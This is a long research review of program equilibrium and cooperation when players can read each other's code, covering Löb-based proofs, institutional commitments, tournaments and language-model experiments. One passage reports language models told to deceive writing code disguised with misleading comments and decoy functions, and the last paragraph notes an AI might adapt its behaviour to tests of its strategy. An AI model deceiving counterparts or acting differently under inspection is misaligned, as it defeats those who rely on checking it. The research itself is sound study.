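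A blunt version of the sceptical case appears in a comment on *Prisoner's Dilemma vs the Afterlife*, a LessWrong post about whether belief in an afterlife encourages cooperation. Another commenter had linked to the paper by Barasz and colleagues and written that they no longer felt much need to consider the hypothesis that rational agents defect in the one-shot or repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The sceptic, who addressed this person as one of the paper's authors, objected that the game between programs is a different problem. In the sceptic's view, the ordinary versions are extremely simple but model many common social problems surprisingly well, whereas the version with readable code is much more artificial, "even in a speculative world of robots". The sceptic thought it far-fetched that solving this version would solve all practical instances of the dilemma.

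Nobody in the thread defended the program game against this charge. A commenter who claimed to have come up with Löbian cooperation also thought it premature to say how rational agents will play, since there is no unique notion of rationality. Another commenter rejected the sceptic's starting point, arguing that even the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of life because its two players are in identical positions and know all the payoffs.

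The ordinary one-shot game leaves out everything the players know about each other's decision-making, and the program game leaves out their uncertainty about it. Real dealings lie somewhere in between. The sceptic is right that a theorem about the program game doesn't solve every practical case, but neither does the standard argument for defection in the one-shot game.

### Information from outside the game

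LaVictoire and colleagues observe that applications of game theory often neglect what real agents know about each other from outside the game. A bank sees a borrower's accounts, for example, and a tenant can ask previous tenants about a landlord.

Such information is common, but only some of it deters defection. Suppose Column cooperates whenever it predicts that Row will. Let a be the chance that Column makes this prediction if Row does cooperate, and b the chance that it makes it if Row defects. With the payoffs used here, Row gets 2a by cooperating and

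3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b

by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if a − b is at least 1/2. If Column's predictions are equally reliable in both cases, they have to be right at least 75% of the time.

A high overall success rate is not enough. If nine landlords in ten are honest and a tenant trusts all of them, the tenant is right 90% of the time, but a and b are both 1, so a landlord who cheats gets 3. References and credit ratings can have the same weakness, because they describe past behaviour and a decision to cheat this time changes them only afterwards. They may help people avoid dishonest partners without giving a partner any reason to be honest in a one-time deal.

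### Bylaws, contracts and price guarantees

Critch and colleagues point out that a company can read another company's bylaws, much as one program reads another's code. They also cite *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, in which players choose "commitment devices" that respond to each other. Critch and colleagues say this model mainly represents commitments between human institutions, such as those in price competition and legal contracts. Its players can also choose whether to make their devices readable, which suits institutions because they can often keep their policies private. LaVictoire and colleagues mention a related framework by Peters and Szentes (2012) for players with incomplete information.

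Price matching is a familiar example of a conditional commitment. Suppose two shops each earn 2 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price, while a shop that undercuts the other earns 3. Shop A promises to match any lower price. If shop B lowers its price, A's price falls too, and B earns 1 instead of 3. B therefore earns more by keeping its price high, and customers pay more as a result.

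A has published a rule in advance, and customers can hold A to it. But A needs to see only B's price, not how B sets it. The guarantee works like tit for tat with a very short delay. If A took a month to notice and match the lower price, B could profit from undercutting for that month.

Conditional promises that are sensible individually can also have bad results together, so someone has to work out their combined effect. If both shops promise to match each other's price, any common price satisfies both promises. But if each promises to beat the other's price by 10%, the prices p and q must satisfy p = 0.9q and q = 0.9p, so both must be zero.

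A contract is even less like FairBot's rule, because it works by changing the payoffs. If the penalty for breaking it is more than 1, defecting is the worse choice whatever the other side does, so two parties can cooperate without knowing anything about each other's reasoning.

The program game has no penalties, but it depends on a computer that runs each submitted file exactly as written. Institutions have only partial substitutes for such a computer. Courts can enforce bylaws, but bylaws leave many decisions to officers, and members can amend them. Bylaws, contracts and price guarantees are therefore good evidence that institutions make commitments that others can read, but they are not evidence that institutions cooperate because they have proved something about each other.

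### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues come closest to translating the proof itself into institutional terms. They imagine two institutions, A and B, whose policies, culture and staff will make each of them cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives inspect both institutions thoroughly and attach their records to a signed "cooperative affidavit", which argues as follows:

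1. This document and the attached records are a self-fulfilling prediction that A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand the document and the records, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies and culture make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore, both institutions will cooperate.

The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalty for defecting. Critch and colleagues admit that the argument is circular, but say that the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes some circular arguments about limited reasoners valid. In their view, most of what cooperation requires happens before anyone signs, when the institutions adopt suitable policies and let each other inspect them.

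The affidavit is a whole argument that refers to itself, but the known proof of Löb's theorem uses a single specially built sentence that does so, and therefore doesn't follow these steps exactly. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the theorem also has a proof that refers to itself as a whole, and they list this as an open problem. The difference is probably minor, because the known proof already leads to the same conclusion for DUPOC, but the practical difficulties are more serious.

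Step 1 depends on records that describe the institutions on the day of the inspection, but B might later appoint a new director or rewrite its policies. Suppose A keeps its promise, and B changes and defects with probability h. A then expects 2(1 − h), which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection if h is below 1/2. So A can tolerate some ordinary staff turnover. But B gets 3 if it changes after the inspection and defects, which gives it a reason to arrange the change. A second inspection just before the deal would help. A rule that delays policy changes until after the deal would also help, but A would have to trust B to follow it.

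In step 2, members of each institution have to be convinced by what they read. DUPOC has a single proof checker, but a large institution may need many people to agree. If ten people must approve the deal and each independently has a 95% chance of being convinced, all ten approve only about 60% of the time.

Step 3 is the weakest. When A's directors conclude that B will cooperate, they also learn that A could get 3 by defecting. Unlike a program, they can reconsider their rule at that point, so the step holds only if their policy binds them or they care about keeping it. If they care enough to give up the extra payoff, they may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

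### Who pays for the inspection

Inspections also cost money. Garrabrant's *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* studies a version of the program game in which programs lose a small amount of payoff when they reason about each other. Two FairBots are then no longer in equilibrium, because CooperateBot does better against FairBot by getting the same cooperation without that loss. But the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and two DefectBots are in a stable equilibrium.

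Institutions could face the same problem. If everyone in a trade checks their partners carefully and deals honestly, a firm can save money by staying honest but no longer checking. Once enough firms stop checking, cheating becomes profitable.

This doesn't necessarily end all cooperation. Suppose authors can choose only CooperateBot, FairBot or DefectBot, and that FairBot costs 0.1 to use. With the payoffs used here, there is also an equilibrium in which each author picks CooperateBot 40% of the time, FairBot 50% and DefectBot 10%. All three programs then average 1.8:

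| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| FairBot | 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8 |
| DefectBot | 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

In this equilibrium some authors inspect, some trust blindly and some cheat, which looks more like an ordinary market than two FairBots do. But the equilibrium depends on the short list of available programs. PrudentBot would exploit the authors who trust blindly, and it would do better than all three strategies unless using it reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

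### Whether Nash equilibrium already requires transparency

Critch and colleagues also argue that standard game theory assumes more mutual understanding than it seems to. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain why players expect each other's choices. Critch and colleagues quote the economist Hervé Moulin, who called Nash equilibria "self-fulfilling prophecies" and wrote that players have to learn which one to play from an invisible mediator or some theory.

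The scheduling game shows why this can be a problem. Suppose Row plans to go to slot 2 because it expects Column there, while Column plans to go to slot 1 because it expects Row there. They tell each other their plans, and each switches to the other's slot. They can repeat this indefinitely without ever planning to meet. If they do settle on a slot, each must have learned something about what the other will do. Critch and colleagues ask why players who can learn this much about each other shouldn't also reveal binding commitments, which could get them a better outcome than the original equilibrium.

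The argument is reasonable for games like this one, where the right choice depends on what the other player does. It is much weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Row can reach the equilibrium without knowing anything about Column.

Knowing what someone will do is also different from knowing how they decide. If Column's assistant tells Row that Column has booked slot 2, Row can go to slot 2. But Row doesn't know whether Column would have changed the booking if Row had planned something else, and a conditional commitment depends on that.

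People can also reach an equilibrium by following a custom. Drivers keep to the same side of the road without investigating each other, and Moulin himself allowed that players might form consistent beliefs by observing past outcomes. Cooper and colleagues note that traditional concepts such as Nash equilibrium were developed without mutual transparency in mind. Critch and colleagues limit their claim to institutions or software systems that can change their own structure, and say only that the necessary transparency would often be enough for commitments. That seems plausible for two companies with months to negotiate, but not for two strangers who meet once.

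### What a reasoner needs

The bounded theorem applies only to agents that can reason in certain ways. Critch and colleagues list three requirements:

- The agents' language can express numbers and computable functions, and lets them introduce abbreviations.
- The agents have some process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs.
- Their language can describe these derivations and refer to what they cost, for example in time.

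Formal proof meets these requirements, but Critch and colleagues think other kinds of reasoning could too. They regard the required abilities as features of general intelligence, because a reasoner that gains them can draw more conclusions.

People with pen and paper can meet the first two requirements, but they meet the third only roughly. A lawyer might say that the board would accept an argument if it had a week to study it, which describes a line of reasoning and how long it would take. But the theorem's proof has to show that one derivation is short enough to fit within another's length limit, and nobody can measure a board's reasoning that precisely.

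Even someone with these abilities may not draw the conclusion. Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that the cure is bound to work, because an ideal reasoner who can prove "if I believe this cure will work, it will" must come to believe that it will. But a real patient can accept the same statement and remain doubtful.

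This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to people, because FairBot's cooperation depends on the same inference. Two managers might agree that if they were convinced they would both cooperate, they would do so, and still not be convinced. If their policy is to defect when in doubt, they will both defect.

Nearly all the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues questioned expected two copies of DUPOC to defect, which suggests that this is the usual reaction. If they had been running two institutions by DUPOC's rule, that belief would have led both to defect. An affidavit could help by giving people the argument they had missed, but cooperation would then depend on whether they found it persuasive, which a mathematical theorem can't guarantee.

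### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Critch and colleagues suggest that their theorems could help explain self-fulfilling prophecies, which social scientists have studied in many settings. For example, teachers' expectations can affect how well students do, and fear of a conflict can help start one. Economists have applied the idea to debt crises, credit freezes and especially currency crises.

Suppose a government is defending its currency against two large funds, and its reserves can withstand one of them selling but not both. A fund that holds gets 0, and a fund that sells alone loses 1. If both sell, the currency collapses and each gains 2. Both funds will hold if each expects the other to hold, but if each expects the other to sell, both will sell and their expectations will have caused the collapse.

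This resembles FairBot's situation, because each side acts on a belief about what the other will do, and those actions make the belief true. But the funds' game already has two equilibria, and an expectation only has to select one of them. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player expects the other to cooperate, each can get a higher payoff by defecting. Two FairBots cooperate because the players submitted programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate. Examples from currency markets don't show that people adopt such a rule when defecting would give them a higher payoff.

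Also, neither fund needs to examine how the other decides. A rumour, a newspaper story or a falling price might be enough to change what both expect. Teachers and students are even less like FairBot. A teacher who expects a student to do well may give that student more attention, and the student may improve over several months without thinking about the teacher's beliefs.

It is also uncertain how often these crises happen the way the models describe. Critch and colleagues cite a model by Azariadis in which self-fulfilling prophecies make up between a third and a half of the possible pricing equilibria, but that fraction does not measure how often they occur in reality. They also quote Paul Krugman, who argued in 1996 that the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for self-fulfilling crises than some researchers had claimed. A currency's collapse can look the same from outside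 whether investors panicked or had good reason to doubt that the government could keep defending it.

Critch and colleagues say that economic models of self-fulfilling prophecies typically involve repeated interaction, or assume an equilibrium without specifying how the players know each other's strategies. Programs could know each other's strategies by reading each other's source code, and their theorems show that a prophecy can then fulfil itself in a single round. Programs are therefore a useful model of how such a prophecy could work, but this is not evidence that traders or governments reason this way.

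### Telling prediction from proof

Most everyday cooperation that follows an inspection has a simpler explanation:

| What happens | Why no self-fulfilling proof is needed |
|---|---|
| A bank checks a borrower's accounts and lends the money | The borrower may have intended to repay anyway |
| Two companies keep a contract | Breaking it would cost more than it gained |
| Two shops keep their prices high | Each can see and match the other's price |
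| Long-standing partners treat each other fairly | Both want future business |
| Two strangers cooperate once | They may care about fairness, or expect the other to notice a plan to cheat |

Cooperation in a one-time deal with no penalty would rule out some of these explanations, but not all. One side might have cooperated regardless, and the other could have learned this by inspection, as FairBot does when it reads CooperateBot's code. The circular argument is needed only if each side's cooperation depends on the other's. Researchers would have to show that each side would have defected without assurance that the other would cooperate, and that each changed its mind after learning the other's condition.

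The theory also predicts that greater transparency could end cooperation between some institutions. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, yet two copies with large budgets defect against each other. Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. They advise such institutions to adopt rules more like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings. Reputation or contracts would not easily explain a case in which two such institutions inspected each other and both then stopped cooperating, without either having found a grievance or a new chance to profit. Critch and colleagues give no example of this.

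## Experiments with submitted programs and language models

It is easier to tell why two programs cooperate in a contest than why two institutions do. The organisers have every program's code and run it exactly as submitted, whereas nobody can see exactly how an institution decides. The contests also show what programs people write when nobody has asked them for a FairBot.

### Programs written by people

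In 2013, the LessWrong post *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* invited readers to write programs for a one-shot, two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program received its opponent's source code. A sample entry in the post ran its opponent against a fixed test program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. TitForTatBot, from the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, follows the same rule. Two copies of the sample cooperate without getting stuck in a loop, because each runs the other only against the test program. But a program can defect while the sample cooperates, and score 3, if it recognises the test program by its exact text and cooperates only with that.

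The tournament drew 21 entries. The top three programs, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, with the winner weighted towards defection. None of the three used proof, simulation or text matching. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, attributes their success to other entries' failed attempts to analyse code. One entrant found that some opponents had defected because of the text of the entrant's program, not its behaviour.

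Random play does not beat a conditional program that works. Suppose a random program cooperates with probability p, and its opponent runs it once and copies the result. Each then cooperates with probability p, so with the payoffs used here the random program's author averages 1 + p, which is less than the 2 from always cooperating. The random programs won because of the opponents they faced, many of which worked badly.

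A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, used a repeated game and gave programs a built-in way to simulate each other without running forever. In one match, the programs cooperated until the last round, when one of them defected. Defecting sooner would not have helped it, because its opponent would have responded by defecting too.

Users of Manifold, a prediction-market site, later held a contest for JavaScript programs of up to 240 characters, which is too short for a proof checker. Programs received the opponent's code and returned 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. One entry counted the ones and zeros in the opponent's code before choosing its action. This kind of text analysis takes little computation, but an opponent can fool it by adding a few characters that do nothing.

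### How well language models read strategies

Language models can now do much of the reading and writing that these authors could not do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested twelve models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines. A model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the program to find the correct answer.

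A model might recognise a famous strategy from its name, so the researchers also removed comments and class names. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
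| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the better models were following the code's logic. They did worse on programs that act randomly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

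However, the test leaves out much of what a player needs to know. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate with a cooperator for ten rounds, so the correct answer is the same for both, although only tit for tat punishes defection. FairBot also has to predict how an opponent will treat FairBot itself, which makes the reasoning circular. The 88% accuracy is an average over programs that nobody designed to mislead the model, and an author who knows which programs a model misreads can submit one of those.

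### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for two-player games. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of a base game. For each program, the model then saw the results and the opponent's code, and wrote a new program. A match consisted of ten such stages, and the researchers ran ten matches for each pairing. The programs also received each other's current code while they ran.

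One base game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid. Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

The researchers gave the authors one of three instructions:

- A *payoff maximiser* only had to get the highest score it could.
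- A *cooperative maximiser* also had to avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, but could defend itself.
- A *deceptive maximiser* could mislead its opponent where this helped, including through the way it wrote its code.

All three kinds of author generally did best against cooperative maximisers. The other two kinds exploited cooperative maximisers only moderately, and deceptive maximisers did not do much better than their opponents.

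GPT-4o classified the programs by strategy. Deceptive maximisers most often tried to exploit an opponent's weakness, and only they regularly wrote programs that seemed mainly intended to mislead. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive maximiser identified the fixed rule its opponent used to choose coins. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to disguise this with a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic" and a decoy function that did nothing. The program it submitted did predict the opponent's move, but left out the comment and the decoy.

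The program writers responded to each other's code. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the programs after the first stage to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and often ended up as versions of tit for tat.

This weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium. A program can play tit for tat without reading its opponent's code, and the players met for ten rounds in each of ten stages, so ordinary repetition could explain much of their cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison in which program authors played the same games without seeing each other's code, which would have shown how much seeing the code contributed.

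Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the kinds of author with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive maximisers, depending on the starting mix. These names describe the authors' instructions, and deceptive maximisers may still cooperate in many rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable populations approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compared only three instructions, whereas a program equilibrium has to withstand every program an author could submit.

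### Looking for similar code

A smaller experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner addressed CliqueBot's problem with extra spaces. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code, even if it was not identical. The programs could search the opponent's text for keywords and patterns, but could not ask a language model about it. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

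Separately written programs can therefore cooperate without matching exactly, at least when the same model writes both and follows the same instructions. Similarity may not have been the reason, because the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the text analysis was inconclusive. Tit for tat alone would produce a similar pattern. The experiment also included no defectors, so it doesn't show whether an opponent could have copied the keywords and then exploited the program.

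### Strategies written in plain language

Glass argues that if a program only sends the opponent's code to a language model for analysis, the program is unnecessary. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, players instead submit their strategies as short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair of strategies plays twice, so that each is the dictator once.

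The two roles together make a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Glass's game, each extra unit is worth less the more a player already has, so a dictator who takes everything gains about 0.68, while the recipient loses about 3.43. If both players share, each gets 6.87 in total, and if both take, each gets 4.11. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. Sharing therefore gives the other player about five times what the sharer gives up, compared with twice in the Prisoner's Dilemma used elsewhere in this report.

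Claude Opus 4.6 judged nine strategies against each other and against themselves:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
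| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's decisions depend on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies did best, and Claude chose to share in 55 of the 81 decisions. But it reached some of these decisions in a way quite unlike a proof. When two Mirrors meet, each shares exactly when the other does, so their rules allow both to share or both to take. FairBot avoids this ambiguity by requiring a proof, which Mirror doesn't. In a match between Mirror and Universalizability, Claude had to decide how two Mirrors would behave, and chose sharing by comparing Mirror with tit for tat. Glass acknowledges that logic alone doesn't force this answer and suggests that it matches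 what Mirror's author probably intended.

The cooperation therefore depends partly on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, although a fallback model made eight of Fable's decisions. Using a model as the judge is much more reliable than comparing text, and it works for strategies with completely different wording. But the same model always interpreted both players' documents. If two companies each used their own model, either model might misread the other company's document, and each company would have a reason to choose a model that interpreted unclear cases in its favour. The nine documents were also short and honest, so the experiment doesn't test strategies written to trick the judge.

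Two cooperative strategies can end up taking from each other because they treat a third strategy differently. The Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and with their own copies, and both punish Selfish. But the Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards defectors, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Chivalry therefore takes from the Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return.

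This disagreement also affects which strategies survive in a population. Glass simulated populations under strong selection for high scores, starting from 2,000 random mixes of strategies. About 80% ended with equal proportions of Mirror, the Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous. The rest ended with Mirror, Chivalry and three other strategies, including Generous. Almost all players shared in both outcomes. Glass also varied the value of sharing and found that cooperation broke down only when the recipient gained less than the dictator lost. Cooperation survived when the recipient gained twice what the dictator lost, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

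### Programs made of numbers

Language models consist of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, that training adjusts. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple game in which a player's "program" is also a number. Each of two players chooses a number θ between −5 and 5. A fixed formula then gives the probability that player i cooperates in a one-shot game with player j:

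pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(5) above 0.99. The number γ determines how strongly each player's action depends on the other's parameter. If γ is 0, each player in effect chooses their own action in the base game.

Both players then adjust their numbers in small steps to increase their own payoffs, much as a training program adjusts the weights of a neural network. Near θ = 0, if Row raises its number slightly, Row becomes more likely to cooperate, and Column's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much. With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs Row 1 and Column's cooperation gives Row 2, so Row gains if γ is above 1/2. For any symmetric game with two actions in which R + T − P − S is positive, the threshold is

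γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In simulations of four games, average cooperation passed 50% close to the predicted threshold.

Players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, but Todorov and colleagues found that at γ = 0.7 two players who both choose 5 are still not in equilibrium. If Row lowers its number to −4.7, Row cooperates only about 23% of the time while Column still cooperates about 85% of the time, and Row's payoff rises from about 3 to about 3.96. At γ = 1.5, Column's cooperation would fall far enough to make this change unprofitable, and the pair is in equilibrium.

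That value means that each player's number affects the other player's action more than its own, which is a strong assumption. A player in this game also can't submit DefectBot, because the formula makes everyone respond to their opponent, whereas in the ordinary program game a program responds only if its author chooses to write it that way.

Todorov and colleagues also let players learn how strongly to respond, using a formula that contained a neural network with four hidden units. Players who started with a strong response reached high joint payoffs, but those who started with none did not reliably learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues had a similar result with similarity scores, where programs that started at random generally learned to defect. Players may therefore fail to learn to cooperate even when access to the other side's parameters makes cooperation possible.

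### Other ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several alternatives to making software agents' code readable, using six language models and more than 50,000 decisions. The base games included a trust game, a three-player public-goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here.

In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome. The last column shows the scores after simulated selection made the more successful models more common:

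| Arrangement | How it supports cooperation | Score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | A third party acts for players who delegate to it | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Players agree to payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation worked less well, with a score of 0.321 when models met new partners each round and saw their partner's recent history. The score fell to 0.227 when they could also trace the histories of that partner's former partners. In theory the extra information should help, because it can show whether the partner had a good reason to defect, but Tewolde suggests that it may have been clutter for the models.

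Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can achieve, in equilibrium, any outcome that all the players strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the base game. In practice, the arrangements' scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.801. A folk theorem for programs likewise doesn't show whether language models would find a cooperative equilibrium, or how often. The ranking of the arrangements may depend on which versions were tested, since Tewolde and colleagues note that the comparison covers only one or two versions of each.

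The arrangements did not include readable code, so the results don't show whether it would work better or worse than a contract. Mediation comes closest, because the players know the mediator's full rule before deciding whether to delegate. But they have to understand only that rule, they can keep their own reasoning private, and the game guarantees that the mediator will follow the rule. Contracts don't require players to read each other's code.

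Glass suggests that models that defect against an opaque opponent would cooperate conditionally if they could read its strategy. This may be true, but the Open-Strategy Dictator Game does not test it, because the model had no payoff of its own and only applied rules someone else had written. A better test would give models their own payoffs in a one-shot game and compare how they play with and without access to the opponent's strategy.

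### Where the cooperation came from

The experiments differ in what players submitted and in why they cooperated:

| Experiment | What each player submitted | Players per game | Repeated? | Main source of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 tournament | A program | Two | No | None among the top three, which acted at random |
| 2014 tournament | A program that could simulate its opponent | Two | Yes | Simulation and past moves |
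| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, main experiment | A Python program, rewritten after each stage | Two | Yes | Mostly past moves, with some analysis of code |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, similar code | A Python program | Two | Yes | Approximate text matching, past moves or both |
| Glass | A document in English | Two | No | A language model's judgement |
| Todorov and colleagues | A number | Two | No | A formula that links the players' actions |
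| Tewolde and colleagues | An action, or a choice to delegate or sign | Two or three | Only with repetition or reputation | Future play, a mediator or payments |

None of these results comes from two programs that each found a proof of the other's cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present formal verification as an advantage of readable code but did no verification themselves, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be proved safe with a machine-checked proof. The only experiment with more than two players per game did not use readable strategies.

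### Short programs and neural networks

When Kimi-K2 submits a Python program, its opponent can read the program but can't inspect the model that wrote it. Apart from random choices, the program's text and inputs determine everything it does, so the opponent can predict its next set of moves. Reading the program isn't enough to predict which program Kimi-K2 will submit in the next stage.

Many AI agents will not act through a short program. An agent that negotiates by email, for example, produces each message directly from its neural network. A company could publish the network's weights, which would be as complete as source code because anyone who also had the instructions and the random choices could reproduce the agent's behaviour. But the weights would be far harder to read. The programs in the prediction test averaged 76 lines, while Qwen 2.5 (7B), one of the smaller models that read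 them, has about 7 billion parameters. A rule that might take one line of Python, such as defecting after an opponent does, could depend on a huge number of the network's parameters, each of which also affects many other things.

Running the network is easier than reading it, and an ε-grounded program only needs to run it. However, the simulation has to use the same instructions and conversation as the real agent, since either can change what a language model does. A company that publishes its model's weights might still keep its instructions secret, as a negotiator would keep a client's lowest acceptable price secret. The other side would then be simulating a different agent from the one it faced.

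Agents could avoid this by delegating individual decisions to short programs, as in the experiments. Delegation works best when the decision is simple enough for a few dozen lines of code and the agent cannot override the program afterwards. It is harder to see how such a program would handle a long negotiation, in which the other side might raise issues its author had not thought of.

Glass points out that outside the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, people would have to learn an AI system's strategy by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings or simulating it. The system might adapt its behaviour to those tests. This cannot happen in the game, because the judge applies the same strategy document that the other players read.
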